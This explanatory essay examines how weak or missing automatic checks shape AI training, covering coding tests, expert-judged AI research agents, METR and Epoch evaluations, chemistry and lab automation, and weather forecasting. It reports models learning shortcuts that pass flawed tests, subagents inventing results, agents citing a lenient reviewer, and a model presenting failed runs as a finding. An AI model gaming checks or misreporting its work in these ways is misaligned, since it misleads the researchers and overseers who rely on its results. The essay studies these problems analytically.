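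Hard problems are the most vulnerable to shortcuts. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's attempts is correct, and one in 20 uses a shortcut that passes the test without solving the problem. A group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of including the shortcut and only a 0.8% chance of including a correct solution. Training will usually reinforce the shortcut long before the model solves the problem properly, and once most attempts use the shortcut, correct solutions become even rarer.

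Stroebl and colleagues raised the concern that models would learn to exploit flawed tests, but they did not train any models. Tan's models learned to exploit weak Dafny specifications.

### Better tests and held-out tests

Rejecting more incorrect attempts makes a passing result much more reliable. If the test in the example accepted 0.5% of incorrect attempts instead of 5%, the share of accepted attempts that are correct would rise from 16% to 66%. At 0.05%, it would be 95%. Accepting all correct attempts instead of 95% of them would raise the share only from 16% to 17%.

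A second test helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. A second test with the same error rates but independent errors raises the share of passing attempts that are correct from 16% to 78%, while one that accepts everything the first accepts leaves it at 16%. *Verification Trap* (2026) shows how tests can share the same mistakes when a language model writes them. When the problem contained a false premise, the model's tests relied on it too. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not reduce the resulting failures on an extended version of HumanEval, and reduced them by only 2.6 percentage points on MBPP.

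Tests can also be too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in a coding benchmark's checks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The benchmark's builders had first blamed the model in all but one case. According to OpenAI, one reason for such defects is that tests taken from a real project check the particular change its developers made, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. A model trained with such tests learns to avoid the good solutions they reject.

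A *held-out* test is not used to compute rewards. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 20% to 60% on the training tests, but only from 20% to 35% on equally difficult held-out tests for the same problems. Much of the apparent progress then probably came from weaknesses in the training tests. The larger hidden test sets for HumanEval and MBPP exposed wrong programs in this way. Hiding the training tests from the model is not enough, because training still rewards whatever passes them.

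Engineers also have to use held-out tests sparingly. If they compare hundreds of versions of a model on the same held-out set and keep the best, they will favor versions that happen to suit that set, just as an agent timing 650 variants favors lucky runs. A held-out test detects a shortcut only if the shortcut fails it. The program that mishandled decimals would still have passed a new set of tests that contained only whole numbers.

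## Open-ended AI research judged by experts

Much AI research has no score, not even a noisy or incomplete one like those for the speedrun and the software fixes. An *open-ended task* has no agreed automatic test of success, and part of the work is deciding what would count as success. For example, someone who asks whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits must first decide which traits to study, how to measure them, and what result would settle the question. No program can check whether those decisions were good, so an expert has to read the work.

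### What a reviewer has to check

A program can check part of a research paper by rerunning the code and confirming that it produces the same numbers. A reviewer also has to judge whether the question is worth asking, whether the data support the claim, whether another experiment would show that the effect has another cause, and what the researchers didn't try.

Checking a paper's conclusions can take as much work as parts of the research itself. A reviewer can ask for a missing control experiment in one sentence, but somebody has to run it. If a paper concludes that no method of a certain kind works, the reviewer needs to know which methods the researchers skipped, and may have to try one. Like the claim that a program has no flaws, this conclusion can be refuted by one counterexample but not proved by any number of failed attempts to find one.

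Conference reviewers seldom go that far. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepted 25 out of 100 papers, they would agree on 12 or 13 of those acceptances. Two committees choosing at random would agree on about six, so the reviews are better than chance but very noisy.

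Noisy reviews are especially easy to exploit when papers cost little to produce. If each paper from an AI system has a 5% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives a 64% chance that at least one is accepted, and the developer can report only the acceptances.

Careful review is more reliable but expensive. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading a paper in depth takes an expert days. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for expert readers, a two-day review costs $960, and the modest training run with 512,000 checks would cost about $490 million. Its 1,000 updates would take at least eight years, even with enough experts to do each update's reviews in parallel.

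### Two questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton, tested AI agents using expert review in what they call *shadow evaluations*. An agent tries to answer the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote it grade the result. The agent can't look up their findings, and they know the question well enough to notice bad choices that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

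The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, on "personas", was about whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN and similar networks, which make predictions about tables of data without retraining for each new table. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a network becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data change without reducing its accuracy. The alarm could not use the correct answers for the new data, and the agent had to explain why its method suited these networks in particular.

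Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. Each had $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the web. The team gave them five days, then extended the deadline to six. The agents could get feedback from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

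The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa gave the personas paper a 2 and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1.

The personas agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose". It trained a model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. Africa noted this might be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. He also wanted a comparison with a model trained on general instructions.

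The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the network, found that they did no better than methods that ignore the network's internals, and concluded that no internal signal would do better. Nguyen knew from his own work that the signals it tried do not help, but he called the general conclusion "proof by example". The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the network's predictions. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, while guessing would score 0.5. Nguyen thought this method largely repeated earlier work.

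The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither did. Both authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also found it interesting that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

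### What the logs showed

The team spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs. The personas agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and compare three methods. It tried one, saw basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the least interesting ones.

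Both agents responded to bad reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting over. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts also raised later. Part of the trouble was that the reviews listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

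The agents also left budget and time unused. The personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although they could check their budgets at any time and had been told to use what was left. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected it again. The model calls for each paper cost between $1,000 and $1,300, not much more than the $960 assumed for a careful review.

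A program could easily have caught some of the failures. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which was enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used the paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool.

The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The agents also dropped claims when the evidence went against them, even though those claims would have made the papers more attractive. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honest account of its limitations.

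### Reviewers who knew

Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in his own way, so they may have been harsher than blind reviewers or have preferred their own approaches. But their main objections, such as those to hand-picked traits and artificial data, were specific enough for other experts to assess, and the AI reviewers had raised many of them too.

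The AI reviewers' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had also reviewed good papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the AI reviewers the two human-written papers, without saying who wrote them, would have been a simple test.

Two papers are also a very small sample, and both were empirical studies aimed at a top conference. The results may not apply to routine research that needs less creativity. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

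The team's own views could have influenced the study's design and the reading of the logs. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of its leaders, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, say they are known for doubting that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that improves AI, will soon produce runaway progress. To limit this bias, they recruited collaborators with different views and reported their disagreements. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents became locked into an early idea.

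Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why weakness at open-ended work could matter even if agents become excellent engineers. If engineering takes 80% of a project's time and agents make it 100 times faster, but the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 4.8 times faster. They caution that nobody yet knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research, since much progress may come from improving measurable things such as efficiency.

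### Twenty-seven hours

METR has compared checkable and judgment-based tasks using newer models. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

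Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would complete 67% of tasks that take people 13.5 hours and 80% of those that take 6.75 hours. A company that needs an 80% success rate could therefore rely on this model only for tasks much shorter than 27 hours. The horizon measures how long the work takes people, and an AI may complete it much faster. In January, METR (2026) corrected the misunderstanding that the horizon measures how long an AI can work on its own.

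Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 20, 2026) that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year.

Long tasks are hard to collect. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take people an estimated eight hours or more. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speedrun, one human attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $4,000. METR had also removed or changed some tasks because their scoring had errors or was easy to exploit.

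The November update included tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. We can't tell from that verdict how close the best designs came to being useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

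Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, so these results don't mean that progress on such work has stopped. But a time horizon on checkable tasks can't be used to predict how well models will design evaluations, because someone can spend 27 hours on a design that nobody wants.

### Epoch grades the work by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on the work its employees do, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the results against lists of requirements they would also apply to a person's work. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand that task over to the model.

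*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Epoch would still have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. Models may also meet the easier requirements first. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

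One mistake shows why this grading takes expertise. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have confirmed the 22% figure, but the conclusion was wrong because the experiment was faulty.

The November round covered six models, including newer ones from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to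 better work by people.

A model can meet 82% of requirements on average without finishing any task. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. If it meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Models can therefore score about the same on standard benchmarks and still differ a lot on work that people have to judge. Employees might judge a different employer's work differently, and Epoch's tasks reflect one research group's needs.

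AI can eventually become good at some tasks that people grade by hand. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step.

### Is the missing check to blame?

Models may do poorly at open-ended research because good research is hard to reward during training. But such work also tends to take longer, depend on unwritten knowledge, and require more of an agent's tools, and any of these could produce the same results.

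Poor tools are probably not the main cause of the failures in the shadow evaluations. Members of the same team had earlier used OpenClaw with an older model, Opus 4.6, to build and release an iPhone app. They also repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. This agent used a dataset with real changes, but it too ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left for developing one properly or writing the paper.

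Better software might still help. A bug forced OpenClaw to restart 14 times during the TabPFN run and five times during the personas run, losing some of its working context each time. The team also put less effort into adapting Codex. When they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup after early trials, it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems.

The decision to stop exploring came after five hours, with most of a week left, so lack of time doesn't explain it. The length of the runs may still have contributed to the failures, because the agents gradually lost track of their instructions as they condensed their records of earlier work. Early trials with reasoning turned off produced worse literature reviews and writing, but the main failures were the same.

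OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents' success on internal research tasks varies more with the kind of work than with the length of the task. In October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By kind of work, the rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the difference between kinds of work may reflect length, since they may not take equally long. The agents also weren't clearly better at work that is easier to check. Engineers can test and time the code that runs a model, but the agents did worst at writing it.

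Missing context is harder to rule out as an explanation. The human authors had spent months on their questions, while the agents started with a short description. But the agents' early hypotheses were good, and even an outsider could have seen that a few failed methods do not prove that all methods fail. In Epoch's October round, Fable 5.1 received many examples of the group's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

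Context may matter more in ordinary company work. If the curve used for METR's time horizons also fits OpenAI's figures, OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on internal research tasks, far below METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic scoring, because the models and tasks differ in other ways too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. A program could score all of them, none involved working with other agents, and few had tight resource limits or penalties for mistakes.

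Epoch's models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This fits the training explanation, but a clear definition would also help a model that had never trained on similar tasks.

METR's test with philosophical arguments better separates some of these explanations. Scoring an argument doesn't require GPUs or a week of planning, and much of the relevant information is in the argument itself. Models still did worse than people, so long projects and poor tools can't explain every weakness in their judgment. A lack of suitable training could explain the result, but the test doesn't show that it was the cause.

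The TabPFN question could provide a more direct test. One agent would get the question as before, and another would also get a program that scores its alarm on hidden sets of real data. If the second agent did much better, the first agent's trouble would be partly due to working without a score. The program still couldn't check whether the agent's explanation of its method was right.

Testing the effect of training would require two copies of a model, only one of them trained on expert grades of open-ended research. Even 5,000 two-day reviews, less than 1% of the checks in the modest training run, would cost $4.8 million.

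## Laboratory chemistry, materials and biology

Some answers have to be checked in a laboratory, such as whether a molecule dissolves in water or how much protein a mixture of chemicals produces. If each of the 512,000 checks in the modest training run were an assay (a laboratory measurement) costing $10, the total would be $5.12 million, which a large company could afford. Time is a bigger problem. If each round of assays took a week, 1,000 successive updates would take about 19 years, even if robots ran all 512 assays in a round at once.

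A laboratory can save time by running fewer, larger rounds. Ten rounds of 51,200 assays would also cost $5.12 million but take only ten weeks. But the results of a round arrive together, too late to improve any of the candidates in it. If most of the candidates share a mistake, a round of 51,200 wastes about $500,000, compared with about $5,000 for a round of 512.

Researchers can also train models on the results of past experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the clearest AI breakthroughs in science tend to come in fields with good stores of data, such as structural biology and materials science. But a database only covers substances that somebody has tested, so it is unlikely to include a molecule that a model has just invented.

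For new molecules, researchers often use a *surrogate measure*, a quick measurement or computed estimate used in place of the slow or costly outcome that matters. For example, a neural network trained on recorded solubilities can estimate a new molecule's solubility in a fraction of a second, but the estimate may be wrong.

### ether0 and its 640,730 problems

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model that learned from both recorded data and surrogate measures. The team at FutureHouse, a research organization, started from an open model with 24 billion parameters and trained it with GRPO on 640,730 problems. Most of the answers are molecules, written as short lines of text. Ethanol, for instance, is written as CCO, which represents two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom and leaves out the hydrogen atoms.

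If a problem asks for a molecule with two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen, a program can check an answer by counting its atoms. It would accept both CCO and COC (dimethyl ether), and both are correct because the problem asked only for a formula. The table shows how the team checked several kinds of problem.

| Task | What the check required | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | The right atoms and no implausible fragments | Whether anyone can make it |
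| Predict the product of a reaction | An exact match with the recorded product | Reactions that nobody has recorded |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A change in the solubility that a trained network predicts | The real solubility |
| Find a reaction that makes a given molecule | Starting materials that are on sale, and the right product according to a trained network | Whether the reaction works |
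| Pick the molecule with a given property, such as a scent | A match with a recorded measurement | Molecules not among the options |

Programs using fixed rules or recorded answers checked about two-thirds of the problems, and trained networks helped check about 29%. The remaining 2 to 3% were multiple-choice questions about properties that no program could predict accurately.

The Molecular Transformer, the network that checked proposed reactions, predicted the right product for 64.1% of reactions on a separate test, while ether0 reached 70%. A model can therefore become better at predicting reactions than the network that checks its proposals. The network probably rejected good reactions more often than it accepted bad ones, because a reaction passed only if the predicted product exactly matched the target. But training could still favor unusual reactions that the network wrongly accepts.

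The team found molecules that passed the checks but contained fragments chemists would not want. They removed these answers from the examples used to combine several specialist models into one, and when such fragments reappeared in later training, they added a bonus for better molecules.

Many of the problems were also too hard to learn from at first. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, solved under 1% of the problems in many tasks. During ether0's training, as many as 90% of the groups of attempts gave no training signal because every attempt in the group received the same reward. The team kept a list of problems on which recent attempts had both passed and failed, and drew part of each batch from it.

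The last phase of training took four days on 384 H100 chips, which would cost about $110,000 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. There were no laboratory costs because other people had already paid for the experiments behind the recorded answers. The check was also reusable, and *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's open-source training tools can now use the ether0 problems to train other models.

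On every kind of problem that required writing out an answer, ether0 beat the leading general models of the time and four human contractors, who could use drawing software but not look anything up. On the multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2%. This fits verifier's law, since a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns full reward. But there were also fewer than 16,000 of these questions, so the difference may be due to too little training on them. All these scores come from new problems graded with the same kinds of checks, not from new laboratory measurements.

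### How far a prediction can stand in for a measurement

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a simple formula for what an imperfect surrogate costs. Suppose that someone scores N candidates with a surrogate and keeps the best one. If the scores and the true qualities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

expected true quality of the winner = ρ × expected score of the winner,

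with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The best of 100 candidates typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Choosing by a perfect measurement therefore gains 2.5, while choosing by a surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 gains only 1.25.

The formula assumes that the surrogate's errors are random, which is optimistic when a search can exploit them. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, a simple trained scorer rated short computer programs, and the researchers measured the programs' true quality by running them. The true quality of the top-scoring program rose as the number of candidates grew to about 512. With 2,048 candidates, it had fallen almost back to the level of a random program, although its score had kept rising.

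They also used a trained scorer as the reward in GRPO. With a fixed scorer, the model's true performance fell by 90% while its score rose. When they kept retraining the scorer on true results for a 10% sample, true performance ended six times as high as with the fixed scorer, but still about 40% below the fixed-scorer model's level before its fall.

A laboratory could use the same method by scoring all 512,000 attempts with a predictor and measuring only 51,200 of them, which would cost $512,000 at $10 each. The evidence that this would work is indirect, because Reddy and Karmakar worked with programs, whose true results are immediate and free of noise. In a laboratory, the predictor would have to guide training for weeks between corrections.

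Materials science has relied heavily on one surrogate, the computed stability of a crystal, which indicates whether the crystal should hold together or break down into other substances. Google reports that its AI tool GNoME found 2.2 million new candidate crystals this way, and that confirming a single stable one can take months of experiments. According to *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, AI has identified millions of stable structures, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them when the review appeared. The calculation doesn't show how to make a crystal, and even a stable one can be very hard to make.

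### The A-Lab's X-ray patterns

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make predicted materials faster. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software identifies the products and chooses what to try next. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, according to the abstract on QxMD, a literature database. At that rate, attempting GNoME's 2.2 million crystals would take about 1,800 years.

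The announcement depended on the software identifying the products correctly. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal reflects X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. The software compared the measured peaks with those expected for the target.

This comparison is difficult when a compound contains two similar metals, because the ordered and disordered versions of the compound can produce almost identical peaks. Each metal has its own positions in the crystal in the *ordered* version, while the two metals share the same positions at random in the *disordered* version.

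A simplified crystal shows why. Suppose it contains iron and cobalt in layers 2.0 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), and the X-rays have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms. Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, relates the wavelength λ and the layer spacing d to the angle θ. It gives θ = 22.6° whether the two metals are mixed randomly or ordered in alternating layers. Instruments report twice this angle, so both versions have a peak at 45.3°. The ordered version repeats only every 4.0 ångströms, which adds a second peak at 22.2°. But X-rays scatter from electrons, and iron atoms have 26 while cobalt atoms have 27, so the extra peak is only about (27 − 26)²/(27 + 26)², or 1/2,809, as strong as the main one, before corrections for angle. Background noise can easily hide a peak that weak, so an automatic analysis might mistake a known disordered compound for a new ordered one.

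In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that two-thirds of the A-Lab's reported successes, or about 27 of the 41, were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-wrote the A-Lab paper, defended the results but conceded that a person could analyze the X-ray data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

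The A-Lab team published a correction more than two years after the original paper (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, and re-analyzed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 identifications and found the other four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. If only the confirmed compounds count as successes and the removed compound also comes off the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. The team also explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily to science.

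The correction supports most of the identifications but gives up the claim that attracted the most attention. It also relies on X-ray patterns, so it can't recover information that those patterns lack. Neutrons would provide a more independent test for some pairs of metals. They scatter from atomic nuclei and easily distinguish iron from cobalt.

What the robots made in those 17 days was still being argued about more than two years later. If a model had been trained on the A-Lab's results, each wrong identification would have rewarded it for a recipe that made the wrong compound. As with flawed software tests, such false positives do the most damage when real successes are rare.

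### GPT-5 and 480 plates of glowing protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose a result that is much easier to measure. *Cell-free protein synthesis* makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Companies use it to make test batches of proteins and some drugs. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how GPT-5 searched for cheaper recipes in Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. The test protein glows green, so its brightness indicates how much protein a recipe has produced. Each round worked as follows:

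1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each.
2. A program rejected any design that broke the laboratory's rules, for example by using an ingredient that was not in stock. The team generated twice as many designs as they needed because some failed.
3. Robots mixed the reactions, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. The team's software returned the results to GPT-5, which analyzed them and designed the next round.

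The program in the second step costs almost nothing to run, and it prevented most wasted experiments. Only two of the 480 plates had seriously flawed designs. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Extra ingredients, many of them suggested by GPT-5 |
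| 3 | 48 | Improved DNA and bacterial extract, web access, data tools, and a paper describing the best previous recipe |
| 4 | 62 | Little besides the new results |
| 5 | 128 | A rubric for choosing among designs |

The six rounds tested 29,527 recipes in six months. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best previous recipe, and produced 27% more protein per liter.

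It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in round 3, just after people improved the DNA and the bacterial extract and gave GPT-5 several new sources of information. The team did not test these changes separately.

The costs support the same conclusion. A liter of the old mixture cost $1,676, and a liter of the new one costs about $1,283. The published figures imply that about four-fifths of this saving came from using less bacterial extract and DNA. But the robots normally added the same amounts of these two to every reaction, so GPT-5 did not choose those amounts. GPT-5 contributed the cheaper ingredients and whatever part of the higher yield came from its recipes. It did anticipate some ingredients of the best previous recipe before seeing the paper that described it.

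Yield in the small wells was itself a surrogate measure, since the $422 figure comes from larger tubes, where reactions get more oxygen and usually produce more protein. Among the six best recipes, the one that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, at 0.29 grams per liter. The recipe with the highest yield in the wells, 0.78 grams per liter, came second to last in tubes. A search that kept only the highest yields from the wells could therefore have discarded the cheapest recipe. The team avoided this by retesting a varied selection of recipes in tubes.

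The results were also noisy. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often differed by more than 40%, as GPT-5 pointed out in its notes. People then adjusted the ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. To get the same precision from the original setup, the laboratory would have needed at least 22 copies of each recipe instead of four.

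Before the first three rounds, another language model graded the designs to help choose which ones to run. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades, and costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, when nobody used grades. The team could not establish that the grading helped, so for this problem they had no good substitute for running the experiments.

GPT-5 used the results to guide its next designs, as in AlphaEvolve's search, and Smith and colleagues do not describe training the model on them. They do say the amount of data is sufficient for reinforcement learning. Including follow-up tests, the laboratory tried 36,000 recipes in six months. At that pace, 512,000 would take about seven years. Training on so few rounds would have to get much more from each result than the modest run does. The data would also cover only one glowing protein. When the team used one of the best recipes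 to make 12 other proteins, their tests detected only nine.

### Ideas waiting for a test

If AI makes it easy to produce hypotheses but not to test them, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech, found signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and an analysis of about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

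Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that people who saved time by using AI saved almost seven hours a week on average, but 46% of them spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. The proportion who did so was highest in health and the life sciences. She points out that in physical fields, checking a model's prediction often means doing the experiment.

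These answers are the scientists' own impressions. The survey recruited them through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI. Google also sells AI tools to scientists, though reporting a growing backlog does little to promote them. A long list of hypotheses does not mean that good ideas are going untested. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined the quality of the ideas, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

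A list of AI-generated hypotheses can shrink when researchers account for the time and money needed to test them. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist system for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers. She and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting how the system had interpreted the question. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) reports that the system then read more than 700 papers overnight, proposed 108 strategies and rejected all but one. The remaining strategy was new to both researchers. When Pertl later repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, the system returned no viable hypothesis.

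### How short a round can get

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and autonomous laboratories as a way to remove it. The project's timing suggests that they could remove much of it. Rounds 3 to 5 took two months, or about 20 days each, but a typical reaction took only 20 hours, about 4% of a round. The rest of the time was spent on things like designing recipes, preparing ingredients and waiting for machines, and more robots and better software could shorten much of that.

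But even if everything else took no time, 1,000 successive rounds of 20 hours would take 2.3 years. Researchers can sometimes change the reaction to shorten it, and Ginkgo's laboratory ran some plates for only six hours, shaking them as they reacted. They can also measure the glow early and predict the final yield, but this again replaces the result with a surrogate.

The growth rate of living cells also limits how fast experiments on them can run. One *E. coli* bacterium, dividing every 20 minutes in good conditions, can become a million in about seven hours. Many human cells divide about once a day, so the same growth takes about 20 days. Growing a thousand cultures side by side doesn't make any of them ready sooner.

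Many experiments also remain hard to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation so far is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. If a study has to follow mice for six months, a laboratory can complete at most two successive rounds a year, even with more robots.

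## Forecasts, clinical trials and theories, where the answer comes late

An answer that takes a long time to arrive delays training only if it isn't already known. Today's five-day weather forecast takes five days to check. But if a model receives the weather of August 20, 2005 and predicts the next five days, a program can compare the prediction with the records immediately. Training is then limited by how many past outcomes people recorded and how closely those outcomes resemble the ones that matter.

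### Nearly 5,000 storms

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones and nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. Its three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That improvement would have taken about a decade at the pace of the previous 20 years.

The network also learns more from each record than it would from a pass-or-fail reward, because the training program measures how far off each number in the network's forecast of the atmosphere was, and in which direction. Forty years of weather at six-hour intervals would supply about 58,000 snapshots of the whole globe. The test is easy to keep fair because the network has seen only the years the engineers gave it.

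The model has also done well on storms that had not yet happened. In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). One storm is weak evidence, but *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a similar result from a preliminary analysis of 13 storms. DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics model. The analysis left out the European model, which has usually been a stronger competitor.

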